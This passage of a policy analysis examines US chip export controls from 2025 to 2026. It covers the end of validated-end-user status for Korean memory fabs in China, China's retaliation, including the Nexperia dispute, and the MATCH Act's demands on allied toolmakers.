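On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would remove the factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian from the list of validated end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs in* (2025) called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole". BIS argued that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege, and that foreign companies should have to apply for licences as their competitors did. It intended to approve equipment that kept the existing factories running, but not equipment that expanded their capacity or upgraded their technology. TSMC's factory in Nanjing also lost its status, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

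The fairness argument is weak. The announcement names no American company that the old arrangement had harmed, and Intel had sold its Dalian factory. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply the Korean factories and could lose orders if those factories stop growing.

Security is a better argument for yearly licences, although BIS did not make it in the announcement. In 2022 Kendler had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in memory as well as logic chips. Under the open-ended permission, two Korean companies could keep installing newer American machines in China indefinitely. If relations with China broke down, neither Seoul nor Washington could get those machines back. Yearly licences let BIS limit how many more the companies install.

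The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year, taking 495 hours in total (*Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2025). That is about half an hour to fill in and submit each application. The estimate leaves out the effect on the companies' investments, which concerns them most.

### What a yearly licence does to a long investment

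The old status ended on 31 December 2025. Techzine reports that the United States approved both companies' equipment shipments for 2026 shortly before then. The table lists the successive permissions.

| Period | Permission | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | One-year waiver | American equipment for the existing factories without further licences |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | Validated end user status, with no end date | At Xi'an and Wuxi, everything under US jurisdiction for making their type of memory, except EUV machines and parts |
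| 2026 | Yearly licences | Certain equipment in limited quantities, but none for expansion or upgrades |
| 2027 | Under negotiation for Dalian in early November 2026 | Not yet known |

A chipmaker needs years to recover the cost of a production line and buys spare parts throughout. Suppose SK Hynix needs five renewals to recover the cost of a new line and thinks each has a 90 percent chance of approval. If the decisions are independent, the chance of getting all five is

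0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

Even if renewal looks safe in any one year, there is therefore a 41 percent chance of trouble before the line has paid for itself. These odds are invented, and BIS has said it intends to keep existing factories running, so the true risk for maintenance may be much lower. But a company that cannot be sure of renewal will invest less, or demand a higher return before it invests.

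The refusal to allow upgrades is a more certain cost. Memory makers replace equipment often in order to keep up with their rivals, and DIGITIMES had pointed out in 2022 that limits on new tools would eventually make their Chinese factories uncompetitive. SK Hynix's most advanced NAND has 321 layers against Dalian's 192. If nothing else about the chip changed, each wafer of the newer kind would hold

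321 ÷ 192 ≈ 1.67

times as much data. The extra layers cost more to make, so the gap in cost per unit of storage is smaller than that, but it widens with each new generation. Blocks and Files estimated that replacing Dalian with factories outside China could cost $10 billion to $20 billion over several years.

Some limits on expansion in China predate the revocation. Companies that accept subsidies under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that funds domestic chip factories, may expand production of advanced chips in China by no more than 5 percent over ten years, and of older chips by no more than 10 percent (DIGITIMES).

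Little is public about licences for 2027. In early November SK Hynix and the Commerce Department were still negotiating one to keep Dalian running, according to AsiaOne. No similar report has come out about Xi'an. The department issued Dalian's 2026 licence only in December 2025, so the delay does not necessarily mean a refusal.

### Dalian and New York

The limit on expansion became a public dispute because SK Hynix wanted to bargain over it. Its American subsidiary Solidigm, which it formed from Intel's old NAND business, was considering building two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, an investment of about $45 billion that could eventually reach $100 billion. The Trump administration had been pressing foreign chipmakers to build in the United States. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Solidigm would go ahead only if it could ship more American equipment to Dalian (The Standard's *SK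 Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*).

The equipment was for Mod B, a second building at Dalian. SK Hynix built it in 2023 but left much of it empty when memory prices collapsed. The company argued that filling an existing cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, was different from building a new factory (The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026)). It also said revenue from Dalian would help pay for New York.

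SK Hynix had the weaker case under the wording of the policy, because BIS had ruled out licences to "expand capacity" and adding machines to an empty hall would do that. Korean media expected Mod B to add 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, raising the site's capacity by half. The company also needed to make more sophisticated NAND there, according to AsiaOne's sources, which sounds like an upgrade. SK Hynix's main argument was that an exception would serve another American goal.

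In late August, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, met Solidigm's executives and seemed eager to find a solution. The company met with the Commerce Department nearly ten times and drafted several versions of its applications. But in late October Kessler still held that the United States did not want more American tools going to China for expansion or upgrades. The department neither approved the application nor formally refused it. SK Hynix also needed a waiver from the Treasury, which controls some American investment in China, and the Treasury said it would wait for Commerce.

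On 4 December New York officials announced that Solidigm had dropped the plan. They had learned this the day before. A spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment, and an unnamed source said that the Dalian licences had still not been granted (The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*).

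The missing licences were one of several causes. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. Solidigm had already suspended a plan to raise money on the stock market, and a federal tax credit for the factory was due to expire at the end of the year. A company with doubts about building in a falling market might have withdrawn even with the licences. SK Hynix is still investing in the United States. It has started building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, and in October it was in talks to lease part of Intel's planned factory in Ohio.

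Even so, the two American aims conflicted. Writing two days before the announcement, Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is imposing costs on the companies whose investment it wants. Lee notes that China's state-run *Global Times* used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. If the licences were the deciding factor, New York lost the factory jobs because of the policy, so Americans shared its cost with the Koreans.

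### More investment in China, and trials of Chinese tools

Both companies increased their investment in their Chinese factories in 2025. Samsung invested 465.4 billion won ($334 million) in Xi'an, 68 percent more than the year before, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. SK Hynix doubled its investment in Wuxi to 581 billion won and raised its investment in Dalian by 52 percent to 440.6 billion won. The total was about 1.49 trillion won, or nearly $1.1 billion. A senior SK Hynix executive told the newspaper that China's share of the company's production had hardly changed and that the company had no plans to scale back.

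These figures are weaker evidence about the yearly licences than they seem, because the old permission was valid until the last day of 2025 and the companies could have been buying early to beat the deadline. Spending plans made since then are better evidence. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks*, reports that both companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 and upgrading existing lines. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on upgrades, unless they can do some of the work with tools that need no American licence, or BIS is treating some improvements as maintenance.

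Booming demand from AI data centres explains much of the spending. Even older memory sold at high margins for most of 2026, and new factories in South Korea will not add much capacity before 2028. So far, therefore, the controls have limited growth and put future production at risk, but current output has held up. Limiting growth can still be expensive. Mod B stayed partly empty through a year of shortages, and prices had started falling by the time the New York plan collapsed.

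Samsung and SK Hynix also appear to be preparing for stricter US controls. In August 2026 Reuters reported that they had spent about two years evaluating etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, for their Chinese factories. According to bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site that relays the report, the companies fear that Washington may one day restrict repairs and spare parts for the Western machines they already have. An analyst at the research firm TechInsights says Chinese tools cost 20 to 30 percent less than comparable foreign ones.

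Both companies denied the report, saying they had done no testing that violates US regulations, which does not rule out tests that comply with them. If the report is right, the trials began around the middle of 2024, a year before the revocation, so the revocation did not start them, though it gave the companies more reason to continue. The companies have not put the machines into wide production use, and AMEC still faces a long approval process and concerns about intellectual property.

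For the controls, the trials matter more than the money involved. American officials want to slow China's chip industry, including its toolmakers. The toolmakers already have a protected market at home, and Deutsche Bank expects them to win 25 to 30 percent of China's $28 billion market for wafer equipment in 2026, or almost 40 percent if lithography is left out. But they lack approval from the world's leading memory makers, which would help them sell to other foreign companies. An American policy that makes Korean factories doubt their supply of Lam and Applied Materials tools gives AMEC a chance to earn that approval.

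The Chinese company YMTC became the world's third-largest maker of NAND memory in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures that The Standard cites. If the Korean factories in Dalian and Xi'an fall behind, some of their customers in China may move to YMTC, and US limits on Korean factories will have helped a Chinese competitor. But letting the Korean factories expand would have put more advanced American equipment in China, with no guarantee of slowing YMTC's growth. BIS has chosen to accept the risk that YMTC gains customers, and Kessler's position on Dalian suggests that it did not change its mind even for a $45 billion factory.

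## 2023 to 2026: Chinese retaliation against allied countries

US controls can lead China to penalise other countries in several ways. If an allied government copies the controls, Beijing can restrict trade with that country, which also serves as a warning to others. It can instead limit exports of a raw material to all countries, reducing supplies even to those without chip controls. A US rule can also apply to a European company because its owner is Chinese, and draw the company's home government into a dispute with Beijing.

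It is hard to tell which Chinese measures are retaliation for chip controls, because China seldom says so and has also had disputes with the same countries over tariffs and Taiwan. The fact that a measure followed a US chip rule is weak evidence, since the United States has issued these rules so often that almost any Chinese measure comes soon after one. It helps to ask whether China treated countries with similar controls alike, what it wanted in return for lifting the measure, and whether another dispute came closer in time. A cost should be attributed to the controls only to the extent that China would not have imposed it without them.

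### Gallium, germanium and other minerals

On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Gallium is used in radio and power chips, and germanium in fibre optics and infrared lenses. China dominates the supply of both. The rule took effect after Japan's equipment controls, which began on 23 July, and before the Dutch ones, which began on 1 September.

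The timing of China's licensing rules for gallium and germanium fits retaliation against the allies, but it also fits a delayed response to the American rules of October 2022. China required licences for exports to every country and said the rules were not aimed at any particular one, as the Dutch and Japanese governments had said of their own controls. Chinese customs data showed no exports of either metal in August 2023. Some buyers had stocked up in July, and shipments resumed after the commerce ministry began granting licences in September. Prices outside China rose over the next two years, partly because of later Chinese measures.

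The link to chip controls is much clearer for China's December 2024 export ban, which covered gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials and applied only to shipments to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's expanded chip restrictions. China's controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 followed President Trump's worldwide tariffs, and their timing does not suggest a link to chip controls.

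Washington later negotiated relief, mostly for American buyers. Under the deal that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in South Korea in late October 2025, China was to issue general licences for these minerals to "U.S. end users and their suppliers around the world". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) called this the de facto removal of the controls China had imposed since 2023. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA a year later that China had suspended restrictions specific to the United States and that the general licensing requirements remained.

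A Dutch company could therefore benefit when it bought gallium to supply an American customer, but the deal included no commitments about its other business. If China introduced the 2023 licence requirements in response to allied chip controls, the United States, which had pressed for those controls, got relief from the requirements before its allies did.

### The 50 percent rule

Until September 2025, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could receive controlled goods if it was not listed itself. On 29 September BIS extended the list's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. BIS adds their stakes together, so holdings of 30 and 20 percent by two listed companies are enough, as the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. Ownership through intermediate companies also counts, but controlling a company's board without owning half its shares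 does not trigger the rule.

The rule covered Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, because the Chinese electronics company Wingtech had bought it in 2018 and BIS had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and similar parts that sell for a cent or two and go into airbags, window lifts and engine controls. These parts are not advanced technology and have no direct connection with AI. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the company had 60 days before the restrictions applied.

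American officials had told the Dutch government on 12 June 2025 that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, would almost certainly have to be replaced, according to meeting minutes in court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). Nexperia's European managers, with support from the Dutch economics ministry, had been trying since 2023 to make the company less dependent on China. They wanted an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing. Zhang rejected the plans, although van Gerven (2025) writes in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that the changes would have let the company qualify as fully Dutch and escape the American restrictions.

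### The dispute over Nexperia

On 30 September, one day after BIS issued its rule, economics minister Vincent Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch government had used since 1952. His order allowed him to block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, gives the reasons for the order: Zhang was moving equipment, money and knowledge to another company he controlled, and there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once the transfer had gone far enough. Karremans insisted that the state was supervising the company and had not taken it over.

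China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. The ban was effective because Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then sends them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines to be cut, packaged and tested.

Three days later a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and placed almost all of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Members of Nexperia's board had brought the case, and the judges found, among other things, that Zhang had ordered $200 million of wafers from another of his companies when Nexperia needed about a third of that. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has blamed both the minister's order and the court ruling for the crisis. The ruling came too late to have caused the export stop, though it may have made the dispute harder to settle.

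On 26 October Nexperia's Dutch headquarters announced that it would stop sending wafers to the Chinese factory. From then on this decision also limited supply, so Beijing's permission alone could not fully restore exports.

A deal between Trump and Beijing eased the dispute. China promised in it to take measures to restart trade from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and on 1 November it offered exemptions for eligible exports. The United States suspended the 50 percent rule for a year from 10 November. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after Chinese officials had begun allowing shipments. The next day MOFCOM (2025) welcomed the suspension as a first step but placed "sole responsibility" for the disruption on the Dutch side. The court's measures stayed in force.

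### Did the American rule cause the Dutch intervention?

Karremans told members of parliament that no other country had put him under pressure. A good deal of evidence suggests that he had his own reasons for the order. The conflict inside Nexperia was two years old, and the court found serious problems without relying on the minister's order. A government that believed it was about to lose a strategic factory could have acted regardless of what BIS did.

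The evidence on the other side is hard to dismiss, though. American officials had raised Zhang's position in June, and the order came a day after the American rule. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) also states that, in its talks with China, the government was trying both to secure Nexperia's exemption from the rule and to counter Zhang's actions.

Zhang's conduct may have been partly a response to the coming restrictions. When the court ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it found indications that he had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" (the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). He stopped keeping to agreements with the ministry and restricted the powers of European managers. On this account, the American threat worsened an existing conflict, which led to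 the Dutch order. The timing makes it likely that the rule at least brought the intervention forward, but the public record does not establish that the intervention depended on it.

### The effect on carmakers

Honda gives the best figures for the damage. In November 2025 it cut its operating profit forecast for the year to March 2026 from 700 billion yen to 550 billion, and estimated the impact of chip shortages at 150 billion yen (Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025)). That was a little under $1 billion at the time. It also cut its sales forecast by 280,000 vehicles, but Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributes this partly to weak demand in Asia.

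The shortage hit Honda harder in North America than in Japan. Honda made 53,646 vehicles in North America in November 2025, compared with 137,161 a year earlier, while its output in Japan fell by only 5 percent. Its US factories made about 48,600 fewer vehicles than in November 2024. Some of the drop may have had other causes, but much of the lost production was evidently in the United States, whose own rule had helped to start the dispute.

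Other companies were less affected. *Nexperia-Krise*, a February 2026 article in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, reports that Honda lost production of 110,000 vehicles in 2025 and Nissan 2,300. Bosch cut the hours of electronics workers at its plant in Salzgitter, Germany. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz prepared for stoppages.

Customers then got around the split, at high cost, by buying wafers from Nexperia in Hamburg, shipping them to China themselves and collecting the finished chips from the Chinese side of the company. Nexperia's European management began investing about €300 million in Malaysia and the Philippines so that it could operate without the Chinese factory.

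Nexperia has not recovered its Chinese business. Its revenue held steady at $2.04 billion in 2025, but it booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). It is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

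Carmakers were short of chips again in November 2026. Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) attributes the shortage to suppliers moving capacity from cars to AI data centres, which left Nexperia with more orders than it could fill. The shortage would probably have arisen even without the dispute over Nexperia.

### The two-month extension of November 2026

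The suspension of the 50 percent rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. On 5 November, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, when the broader trade truce with China expires. BIS gave no substantive reason and did not consider the public comments it had received. China announced a matching extension of its pause on the October 2025 rare earth controls.

Those rare earth controls were probably partly a response to the 50 percent rule. China announced them on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the rule, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the suspensions of the rule and the controls as an exchange. The tariff war was also under way, so the rule is unlikely to be the only cause. The paused controls would have applied worldwide, so the deal between the US and China also mattered to allied manufacturers.

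BIS has not repealed the rule, and it will take effect in January unless the agency acts again. It would then probably cover Nexperia again, because the rule depends on ownership. The court moved the voting rights to an administrator, but a Wingtech holding company still owns the shares. In November the court-appointed officials began looking for investors in a majority or minority stake (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Selling a minority stake would leave Wingtech with more than half the company, so Nexperia would still need an exemption from BIS.

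### China's measures against Japan

Japan has restricted more types of chipmaking equipment than the Netherlands has. In 2026, China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses), and in September it added duties on a Japanese chipmaking chemical. These measures were not necessarily retaliation for Japan's support for US chip controls.

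The chemical is dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit thin films of silicon and other materials. Japan leads in the ultrapure kind. Since 8 September, Chinese importers have had to pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2 percent of the value of Japanese supplies. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) names Shin-Etsu Chemical among the affected producers. China officially says Japanese companies were selling the gas too cheaply and harming Chinese producers. The deposits are provisional until China finishes its investigation.

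A recent dispute over Taiwan explains the measures better than chip controls do. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan, and relations have been strained since. Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* describes the deposits as apparently part of Beijing's trade campaign over those remarks. Japan's main equipment controls had been in force for more than three years by the time of the deposits.

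The comparison with the Netherlands also suggests that China was not retaliating over chip controls. If China had been punishing countries for restricting chipmaking machines, the Netherlands should have faced similar measures, but Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, complained that China's dual-use limits targeted "only Japan". China's choice of a chipmaking chemical is weak evidence that it was retaliating over chip controls, because it might have chosen the chemical to put pressure on an industry where Japan is strong, or simply to protect its own producers. A Chinese demand that Japan relax its equipment controls in return for lifting the measures would be a reason to reconsider this conclusion.

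### Which costs belong to the controls

| Chinese measure or loss | Who bore the cost | Due to US export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences, 2023 | Buyers worldwide | Probably in part, through the American and allied chip rules |
| Ban on mineral sales to the United States, December 2024 | Mainly American buyers | Yes, on the available evidence |
| Rare earth controls, April 2025 | Buyers worldwide | No, they followed US tariffs |
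| Wider rare earth controls, October 2025, since paused | Buyers worldwide | In part, alongside tariffs |
| Nexperia export stop and the company's split, from October 2025 | Nexperia, Honda and other manufacturers | In part, alongside the management dispute and decisions in The Hague and Beijing |
| Dual-use limits and chemical duties on Japan, 2026 | Japanese companies and their Chinese customers | No evidence so far |
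| Shortage of car chips, November 2026 | Carmakers | No, the cause was demand from AI data centres |

Only one Chinese measure can be attributed almost entirely to chip controls, and it was aimed at the United States. The largest documented losses among the allies are Honda's 150 billion yen and Nexperia's $1.18 billion. Both come from a US ownership rule that applies to the whole Entity List, and each figure is an upper limit on what that rule could have cost the company. BIS could have written the rule without restricting any AI chips.

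## 2026: the MATCH Act and the allies' response

Since December 2024 the Netherlands and Japan have avoided the American licence requirement for chipmaking machines because BIS put them on a list of exempt countries. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would make that exemption conditional. Allies that make the machines would have several months to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act.

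### What the bill asks of allies

Members of Congress introduced two versions of the MATCH Act in April 2026: the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. Michael Baumgartner, the House sponsor, then rewrote his bill for a committee vote as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). All three texts call for allied governments to adopt a countrywide control on certain machines and a separate control on certain Chinese factories.

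The countrywide control applies to every Chinese buyer. In both introduced texts it covers all immersion DUV machines, and the House text specifies that this is regardless of overlay, the accuracy measure in the Dutch rules. The Dutch government now decides case by case on applications to export the models it controls. Under the bill it would have to refuse them, even if the Chinese buyer made chips for washing machines. This is deliberate, since a summary in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes a ban on equipment for both "advanced and legacy chips".

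The factory control covers far more goods but fewer buyers. It applies to any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, and to all the factories of certain companies. The bill includes SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC by referring to an older defence act, and the introduced texts add Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong and every Chinese toolmaker. Allies could not let their companies send these factories anything that US rules cover or could cover. A single chip can be enough to bring a product under US rules, so this could include an ordinary pump with an electronic controller.

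Servicing has a broad definition too. It includes repair and calibration, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and even advice on good maintenance practice.

The countrywide control exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, so Samsung and SK Hynix would keep their yearly licences from BIS and would not face a ban under this bill. Under the introduced texts, however, a company with a joint development or similar agreement with a Chinese toolmaker would itself have counted as restricted. A Korean chipmaker that tested AMEC's etching machines under such an agreement might therefore have lost access to American and allied equipment. Baumgartner's rewrite dropped that clause.

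The bill's deadline applies to any friendly country that makes the listed equipment, and the definition of equipment includes components. The deadline could therefore apply to Germany, because Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's main suppliers, are German. The rewritten bill requires American officials to consider optics and lasers when they draw up their list.

### What happens if an ally does not match

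American officials would negotiate first. The Senate text describes an agreement as the best path and calls for an assessment of "positive incentives", but provides none. At the deadline, the House version requires officials to list the countries that have not complied, while the Senate version requires them to certify for each country that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine American security.

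The Commerce Department would then have to apply the countrywide control to machines made by companies in a listed country, require those companies to get an American licence for servicing at the restricted factories, and prohibit all exports it can bring under US jurisdiction from going to those factories. It could claim jurisdiction over the foreign machine directly or restrict the use of an essential American part. For ASML, that part could be the light source from San Diego. The House rewrite also mentions removing exemptions for allied countries, which would end the December 2024 arrangement.

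The department could lift these controls once the ally adopted its own. It would have to restore them within 60 days if officials decided that the ally had materially weakened its rules. Under the House rewrite, that includes weakening through "licensing administration policies or practices". For example, a Dutch minister who adopted a presumption of denial and then approved many applications would risk bringing the American controls back.

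### What changed in April

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House rewrite, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Sales of listed machines to China | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
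| How the text identifies machines | By name, including immersion DUV and cryogenic etching | By name, including immersion DUV and cryogenic etching | By numbers on the US control list |
| Chinese companies named as a concern | 15 | 5 | None |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

An amendment removed the bill's blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and are useful for making memory chips, but left the core of the bill intact, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The amended bill still seems to cover immersion machines. One of its list numbers is for lithography equipment, and the text waives one of that entry's technical limits, apparently so that machines are covered regardless of their overlay. The amended bill no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, but it would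 still restrict any of their factories in China that make advanced chips.

The change on servicing may be smaller than it looks. The rewrite requires a licence for servicing but does not specify how officials should judge applications. But it also requires officials to certify each year that servicing licences get "the same standard" of review, and this requirement directly follows a clause that sets a presumption of denial for sales. "The same standard" could mean that servicing faces the same presumption, or only that American and allied officials must apply the same test.

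If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline in the Senate version would fall on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension. The deadline in the House version would fall on 28 August, or 27 October if extended. Officials can grant the extension only if allies are already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls.

Even a willing ally might need more than the bill's 240 days. The Dutch and Japanese governments can refuse licences for machines on their national lists, and the Dutch could add the remaining immersion models by regulation, as they have done before. The factory control is harder to adopt because, as Allen and Goldston found in early 2025, neither government had the power to forbid the sale of an unlisted pump to SMIC. Unless they have since gained that power, they would need new legislation, which could take longer than the bill allows. The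 bill accepts other policies with the same practical effect, but American officials would decide which ones qualify.

### From committee to the defence act

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the rewritten bill by 36 votes to 8, after adopting a further amendment by Baumgartner. The committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) covers 22 measures, only two of which drew more opposition than the MATCH Act. The committee was more united on working with allies than on setting them a deadline, as it approved a bill on coordinating chip supply chains with other countries by 44 votes to 0.

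In June, Baumgartner also offered the bill as an amendment to the House's defence legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240 days and the 60-day extension but made two small diplomatic concessions. American officials would consult allies when choosing which equipment to control, and they could tell Congress in confidence that allies had complied. The Dutch government lobbied against the bill that same month.

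By October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees called for the final defence bill to include the MATCH Act. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that two weeks later a spokeswoman for Pete Ricketts, the Act's lead sponsor in the Senate, said she expected it to be included. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, was in Beijing that day and told reporters that his government was focused on stopping the Act.

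The last consent came on 3 December from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. The next day, Maggie Eastland reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard that negotiators had made minimal changes to the bill and to two others on AI chips. They did soften the servicing provisions, so companies such as ASML will need American permission to maintain restricted machines instead of being banned from doing so. Europe's protests in November probably did not produce this change, since the House committee had made much the same one in April.

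Congressional leaders had not published the final text by then, and Eastland does not give its deadline. Both chambers still have to pass the defence act, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for the last half century.

The Trump administration's position is less clear than Congress's. The White House usually lobbies for final changes while negotiators reconcile the House and Senate versions of a bill. In 2025 it supported Nvidia's successful campaign to remove another chip measure from the defence act at that stage. The MATCH Act's survival therefore suggests that the White House did not try very hard to stop it, but is only weak evidence that the White House wanted it.

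The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*, which relays a Reuters report. Congress may have voted by then, and Trump cannot veto the MATCH Act without vetoing the whole defence act. Jetten may have more chance of influencing how the administration uses the law, including whether it would grant an extension and whether it would judge Dutch controls to have the same practical effect as American ones.

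### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the bill object most to the unequal treatment of toolmakers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls it a major gap that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. The complaint is fair for Tokyo Electron, which has American rivals, but weaker for ASML, which has none in lithography. For ASML, the better argument is that its engineers help keep restricted factories running.

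Chinese stockpiling strengthens that argument. Limits on servicing also affect machines that Chinese companies already own, so they would slow production sooner than limits on sales. The texts also treat stockpiling as a reason for haste, since they require officials who want an extension to report what they have done to stop China from buying more machines in the meantime.

The sponsors also want to stop relying on buyers' promises about how they will use a machine. An immersion machine bought to make older chips can also make some advanced ones, as SMIC's 7-nanometre chips showed. With a countrywide ban, Dutch licensing officials would no longer have to guess what a buyer intends, but factories in China that make ordinary chips would also lose access to the machines.

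Some claims made in support of the bill are overstated. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Brian Mast said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". China already has many such machines and would keep them. Mast also said that China probably could not replace the tools for years, which is more plausible but is a forecast.

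Congress also wants a statute that would stop a president from abandoning the equipment controls without its approval. ChinaTalk notes that the Trump administration had not substantially updated those controls since December 2024 and had considered loosening some chip controls. ChinaTalk describes controls set by statute as almost immutable, but the House text would expire after five years.

### The Dutch and European case

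EU trade ministers discussed the bill in Brussels on 30 November, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joining by video. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, according to a Politico report relayed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Ireland also backed the Netherlands, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Poland's deputy minister, Michał Baranowski, urged both sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other.

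The main objection is about sovereignty. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner. The Dutch government had argued in June that it must decide on its own export controls. When it adopted controls in 2023 and 2024, under American pressure, it chose which machines to cover and kept the right to judge each sale. Under the MATCH Act, it could still write its own rules, but they could not be more lenient than the American ones.

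Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and that there was no "leakage". ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026) quotes him as saying that Europe had handled exports of these technologies rather well. If he meant illegal exports, he may be right, but the sponsors object mainly to sales and repairs that Dutch and Japanese law allows. Better enforcement of European rules would not settle the disagreement, which is about how much China should be able to buy.

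Dutch and German critics think the cost is out of proportion. Nicole Maes, a Dutch member of parliament, called the bill "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy". ASML expects about 20 percent of its sales this year to come from China, so "disastrous" is a strong word for the harm to the company, and even more so for the harm to the country. Zeiss, which sells fewer lenses when ASML sells fewer machines, warned that the measures would put a disproportionate burden on European technology companies and could disrupt supply chains. But the argument about proportion does not depend on ASML's profits, because the countrywide ban would cover machines for ordinary chips, and the bill's sponsors would have to show that the military benefit justifies that.

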